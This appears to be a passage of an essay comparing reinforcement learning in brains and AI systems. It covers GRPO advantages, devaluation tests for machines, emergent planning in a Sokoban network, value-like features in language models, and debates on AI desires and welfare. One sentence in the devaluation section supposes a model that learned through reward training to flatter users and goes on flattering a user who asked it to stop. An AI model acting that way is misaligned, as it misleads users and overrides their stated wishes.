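A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then often train it further with reward. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of responses that earned more reward than a baseline. The older standard method, PPO, gets this baseline from a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with a method called GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

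advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one answer out of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets only +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, just as a rat learns nothing from a pellet it fully expects.

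The group average estimates how well the current model does on this question, much as V(s) would. But the program recalculates it for each group and then discards it, so it is not a cached value.

Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, and that interest in them has recently returned. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, the researchers found that critics generally helped when each update used few attempts. In maths, the advantage disappeared once each update used about 1,000 answers. An animal usually gets one outcome at a time, so it might benefit from a critic more than a language model does. That possible benefit is a reason why brains might have evolved critics, but it isn't evidence that they did.

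Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that training without a critic still involves value. After the model produces an answer, the training program works backward through the network to find how each weight should change. In a simplified, continuous version of a language model, this backward signal is on average the slope of the value function, which is how much a small change in the network's state would change future reward. Real models pick one word or word fragment at a time, which interrupts the signal, but the error should be small where the model is nearly certain what comes next. Even if this is right, the signal exists only during training, and the finished model does not store it as an estimate of reward.

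### A devaluation test for machines

If engineers changed the rule that assigns reward without retraining the system, none of these three systems would behave differently, because the same weights and input give the same output, apart from any random choice between actions. A system that planned would fail this test too, because it would have no information about the change. A fair test has to inform the system that the outcome is now bad, as the illness did for Adams and Dickinson's rats.

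A deep Q-network with fixed weights can receive this information only through its input. Suppose it values pressing a lever at 0.9 and waiting at 0.2, and engineers put a warning sign beside the lever. Unless such signs affected rewards during training, the network has not been trained to stop pressing when it sees one. It would also keep pressing for longer than the rats did. A rat presses less when no food comes, but the network's value for pressing would still be 0.9 after a thousand unrewarded presses. A trained actor with fixed weights would also keep pressing, although it stores a tendency to press rather than a value.

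Engineers could instead leave learning switched on while the agent eats bad pellets in another room. This would not change the value of pressing in a table of Q-values, but it might in a neural network, because the same weights contribute to the values in both rooms. The agent could then press less without having learned that pressing brings pellets. A test with two levers and two foods would help to detect this, as it does in rats, because an agent that knew which lever brought which food should press less only on the lever for the food that had gone bad.

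A language model can learn of a devaluation by reading about it. If it has been using an online tool to look up exchange rates and reads that the tool now gives false figures, it may stop using the tool at once, with no change to its weights. That would count as goal-directed behavior in a devaluation test. Other tendencies might be more like habits. For example, a model that learned to flatter users through reward training might keep flattering a user who has asked it to stop.

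| | Deep Q-network | Actor-critic agent | Language model trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses to act | Q-values | Action tendencies | Probabilities of the next piece of text |
| Cached values after training | Yes | Only if engineers keep the critic | No separate store |
| Learning in use | Usually none | Usually none | Weights usually fixed, but it adapts to text in the prompt |
| Reward rule changes without any news | No change | No change | No change |
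| The input reveals that the outcome is now bad | No change, unless training covered such cases | No change, unless training covered such cases | Can change at once |

Brains differ from all three because they keep changing their connections while they act.

### Planning after model-free training

The term "model-free" describes how a system learns, and a system that learned this way may still plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so predicting the results of a push increases reward. The designers gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure. But it had a memory and processed each position three times before moving, so training could develop any computation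 that increased reward, including this kind of prediction.

Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the network's future moves from its internal activity. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. In one position, the network first represented a short route for a box, dropped it because it was impossible, and formed a longer one. Altering these internal plans changed what the network did. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a learned model of the game. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values at obstacles erase the last few steps.

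The Sokoban network can plan a route through a maze it has never seen, but its goal is as fixed as a habit. If engineers started to penalise it for putting boxes on targets, it would keep putting them there, because nothing on the board would look different.

The same could be true of a brain. Even if dopamine were a purely model-free teaching signal, the circuits it trained might learn to plan. We therefore cannot tell from the teaching signal alone how an animal chooses.

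### Value-like signals inside language models

A language model may also represent values internally, even if its training method does not store any. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave a text version of the two-step task to Meta's Llama 3 70B. Going left or right led to an "apple" or an "orange" state, where a second choice earned points. Llama's weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best strategy. A Q-learning model described its choices better than a model based only on immediate reward, and much better than one based on repeating earlier actions.

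The team then separated the network's activity into simpler features and looked for one that tracked the temporal-difference error. The best match in one layer had a correlation of 0.58. When they switched this feature off, Llama did worse at the task and behaved less like a Q-learner.

This is causal evidence that the feature matters, but it does not show that Llama's learning was model-free. In the basic version of the task, each first choice always led to the same state, and none of the three models the team compared used planning. Without rare transitions, a planning model might have fit Llama's choices just as well.

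Llama had also learned only to predict text, not to earn reward. In another of the team's tasks, it was given the moves of a Q-learning program in a small grid, and some of its features tracked that program's values and errors. A similar error signal appeared when Llama predicted a sequence that involved no reward. A value-like signal in a language model may therefore represent another agent's reward, or something other than reward, and does not by itself show that the model wants anything.

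Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in small open models solving maths and reasoning problems. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using the model's internal activity before it began writing the answer. The classifier needed less than 1% of the units in a layer, which the team called value neurons. Across four models and two sets of problems, its predictions scored 0.67 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the question's length scored 0.62, so these units may partly reflect how hard a question looks.

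Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer reduced one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to an average of 20%. Switching off the same number of random units lowered it by less than one percentage point. Factual recall stayed about the same in the one layer where the team tested it. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that are unusually active. Disabling such units could damage reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

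They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity indicated whether the latest paragraph had made a correct answer more or less likely. The name overstates the similarity, because a dopamine burst can make a rat learn, while these units are in a network whose weights do not change as it writes. The closer counterpart to dopamine's teaching signal is the advantage, which the training program calculates outside the network.

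### How alignment writers use the brain

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and some use the brain as an example of how reward produces motives. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes proposes that the brain learns both a model of the world and how desirable the plans and thoughts within that model are. In this account, these learned values are a person's desires, and reward prediction errors only edit them.

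On this view, a learner generally wants the things that predict reward rather than reward itself. A child who enjoys candy comes to want candy. The child may later learn that candy causes certain signals in the brain, but by then candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error is left to make the signals desirable. For the same reason, rats learn little about a light that accompanies a sound already predicting the outcome.

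In Byrnes's theory, the brain attaches values to things a person can imagine. The theory does not require cached values for single actions, so it could be true even if habits came from repetition. It does require something like a reward prediction error, so the experiments by Jeong and colleagues threaten it more than any result about habits does.

Bodily needs also complicate the comparison. Byrnes suggests that the brain predicts, for example, how much salt a plan will bring, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem weigh this prediction by the body's current need. That explains why salt-deprived rats immediately approached a lever associated with salt, but not why other rats had to taste sugar water while thirsty before they favoured the action that had produced it.

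A bolder proposal is that human preferences are the critic's estimates of future reward. If AI systems worked this way, engineers could read a system's aims from its critic and change them by editing the critic's values, without understanding the rest of the network. This approach works only if the critic takes part in decisions. In Greenstreet's model, an expert mouse's critic still predicts reward but no longer influences which way the mouse turns. Editing that critic would affect what the mouse learns next, but not its next turn. The approach also can't be used on an agent if engineers have deleted its critic after training.

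A standard objection to this proposal is that most people who have never taken heroin don't want to, even though their reward systems would respond strongly to it. Supporters reply that when people think ahead, the critic evaluates everything they imagine, including withdrawal and a ruined life. This is plausible, but the preference for avoiding heroin then depends on a model of the world as much as on the critic.

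Some alignment writers think that human values such as fairness are mainly concepts that people learn through language and culture, and are only loosely tied to reward. Lever experiments in rats cannot test this view. It is consistent with the finding that Eder's participants stopped responding to a currency's cue once they were told that the currency was worthless, though responding to a cue is very different from valuing fairness. The view is often combined with the assumption that the basal ganglia are a model-free actor-critic system. The claim about language does not depend on that assumption, for which the evidence is now weaker.

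Another argument is that a model-free agent can have intentions, even though people usually associate intention with planning. In this argument, model-free agents are like fast, automatic thinking rather than slow deliberation. The Sokoban network can plan after model-free training, so the comparison does not hold for all model-free agents. It is also uncertain whether fast thinking in people is model-free, because the fast errors of Hardwick's participants may have come from repetition. An agent that acted only on cached Q-values could at most intend the action itself, because those values do not represent any outcome it could intend.

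### Agency, feeling and welfare

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even simple reinforcement learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern. The argument has three premises:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind carries out and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement learning programs carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
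3. These operations are relevant to how well things go for the agent.

The evidence about brains bears on the second premise. Tomasik treats the match between dopamine bursts and reward prediction errors as established, but that match is now much less certain. The premise requires only a resemblance, though, and Tomasik allows that brains may also plan or learn a policy directly. If brains did not use cached values, the argument would be weaker for programs such as deep Q-networks, but some resemblance would remain.

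The third premise is more doubtful. Tomasik distinguishes learning, wanting and liking, and suggests that pleasure comes from the reward r rather than the error δ. Berridge's rats still reacted with pleasure to sweetness after losing nearly all their dopamine. If pleasure is what matters morally, a program could use the same learning rule as the brain and still lack pleasure, since its reward is only a number.

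In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead can also act for reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin adds that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, while the supervised learning used to train spam filters does not. The success of reinforcement learning in explaining animal behaviour makes its link with agency more natural, but neither paper's conclusion requires the brain to use cached values. The Sokoban network complicates the division between minimal agency and acting for reasons, because it learned part of a model even though its designers gave it none. If acting for reasons depends on searching ahead, we have to examine what a system does after training, because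 its training method doesn't settle whether it searches ahead.

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin proposes that such an experience picks out something present or imagined and motivates an action that implies an evaluation of it, such as approaching it or learning to avoid it. The experience must also be conscious, and it probably feeds into further thinking instead of causing the action directly. Butlin contrasts this with the case of someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning, which does not imply that they evaluate the junction as good or bad.

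AI systems differ in how well they meet these conditions. In a simple network, the reward changes the weights after the network has processed its input, so the reward cannot be part of an experience of that input. This argument does not apply to systems that receive their past rewards as input, as Llama did in the two-step task. The outputs of a deep Q-network are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation. The value network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a better candidate because it evaluates positions the program might reach and so influences the next move, without any reward or learning during the game. Butlin attributes evaluative signals in language models more to the modelling of a persona than to reward training.

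None of these conclusions depends on the brain using cached values. Even if the brain did store Q-values for habits, Butlin's reasoning about deep Q-networks suggests that they would not be pleasures or pains either.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems plausibly have desires and wellbeing. Their argument does not appeal to reinforcement learning. They focus on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent has a file of sentences that record what it has observed and what it wants. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

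Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences recording what a language agent wants count as desires on most theories, because they have content and combine with recorded beliefs to produce action. If a life goes well when desires are satisfied, then these agents have wellbeing. A language agent should also do well in a devaluation test, because its next plan should change if experimenters replaced a sentence saying it wants a party with one saying it no longer does.

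Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence is enough for the agent to have a desire. On Schroeder's theory it is not, because the sentence does not drive learning from reward. On Smithies's theory, the agent would have to enjoy imagining the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a theory based on pleasure could exclude language agents if those agents cannot be conscious, but point out that most theories of desire do not require consciousness.

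They also deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then starts to see an unchanging white field. This experience does not seem to make its achievements or satisfied desires any better for it. A critic could reply that the being needs awareness of those achievements and satisfactions, which a white field does not provide.

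Compulsions are a problem for the view that satisfying people's desires is good for them, since the man who turns on radios seems to gain nothing by it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest counting only desires that respond to reasoning about how to achieve one's goals. The language agent's wish for a party could still count under this restriction, but any cached value behind the driver's turn toward the old house would not, even if Haas is right that such a value is a desire.
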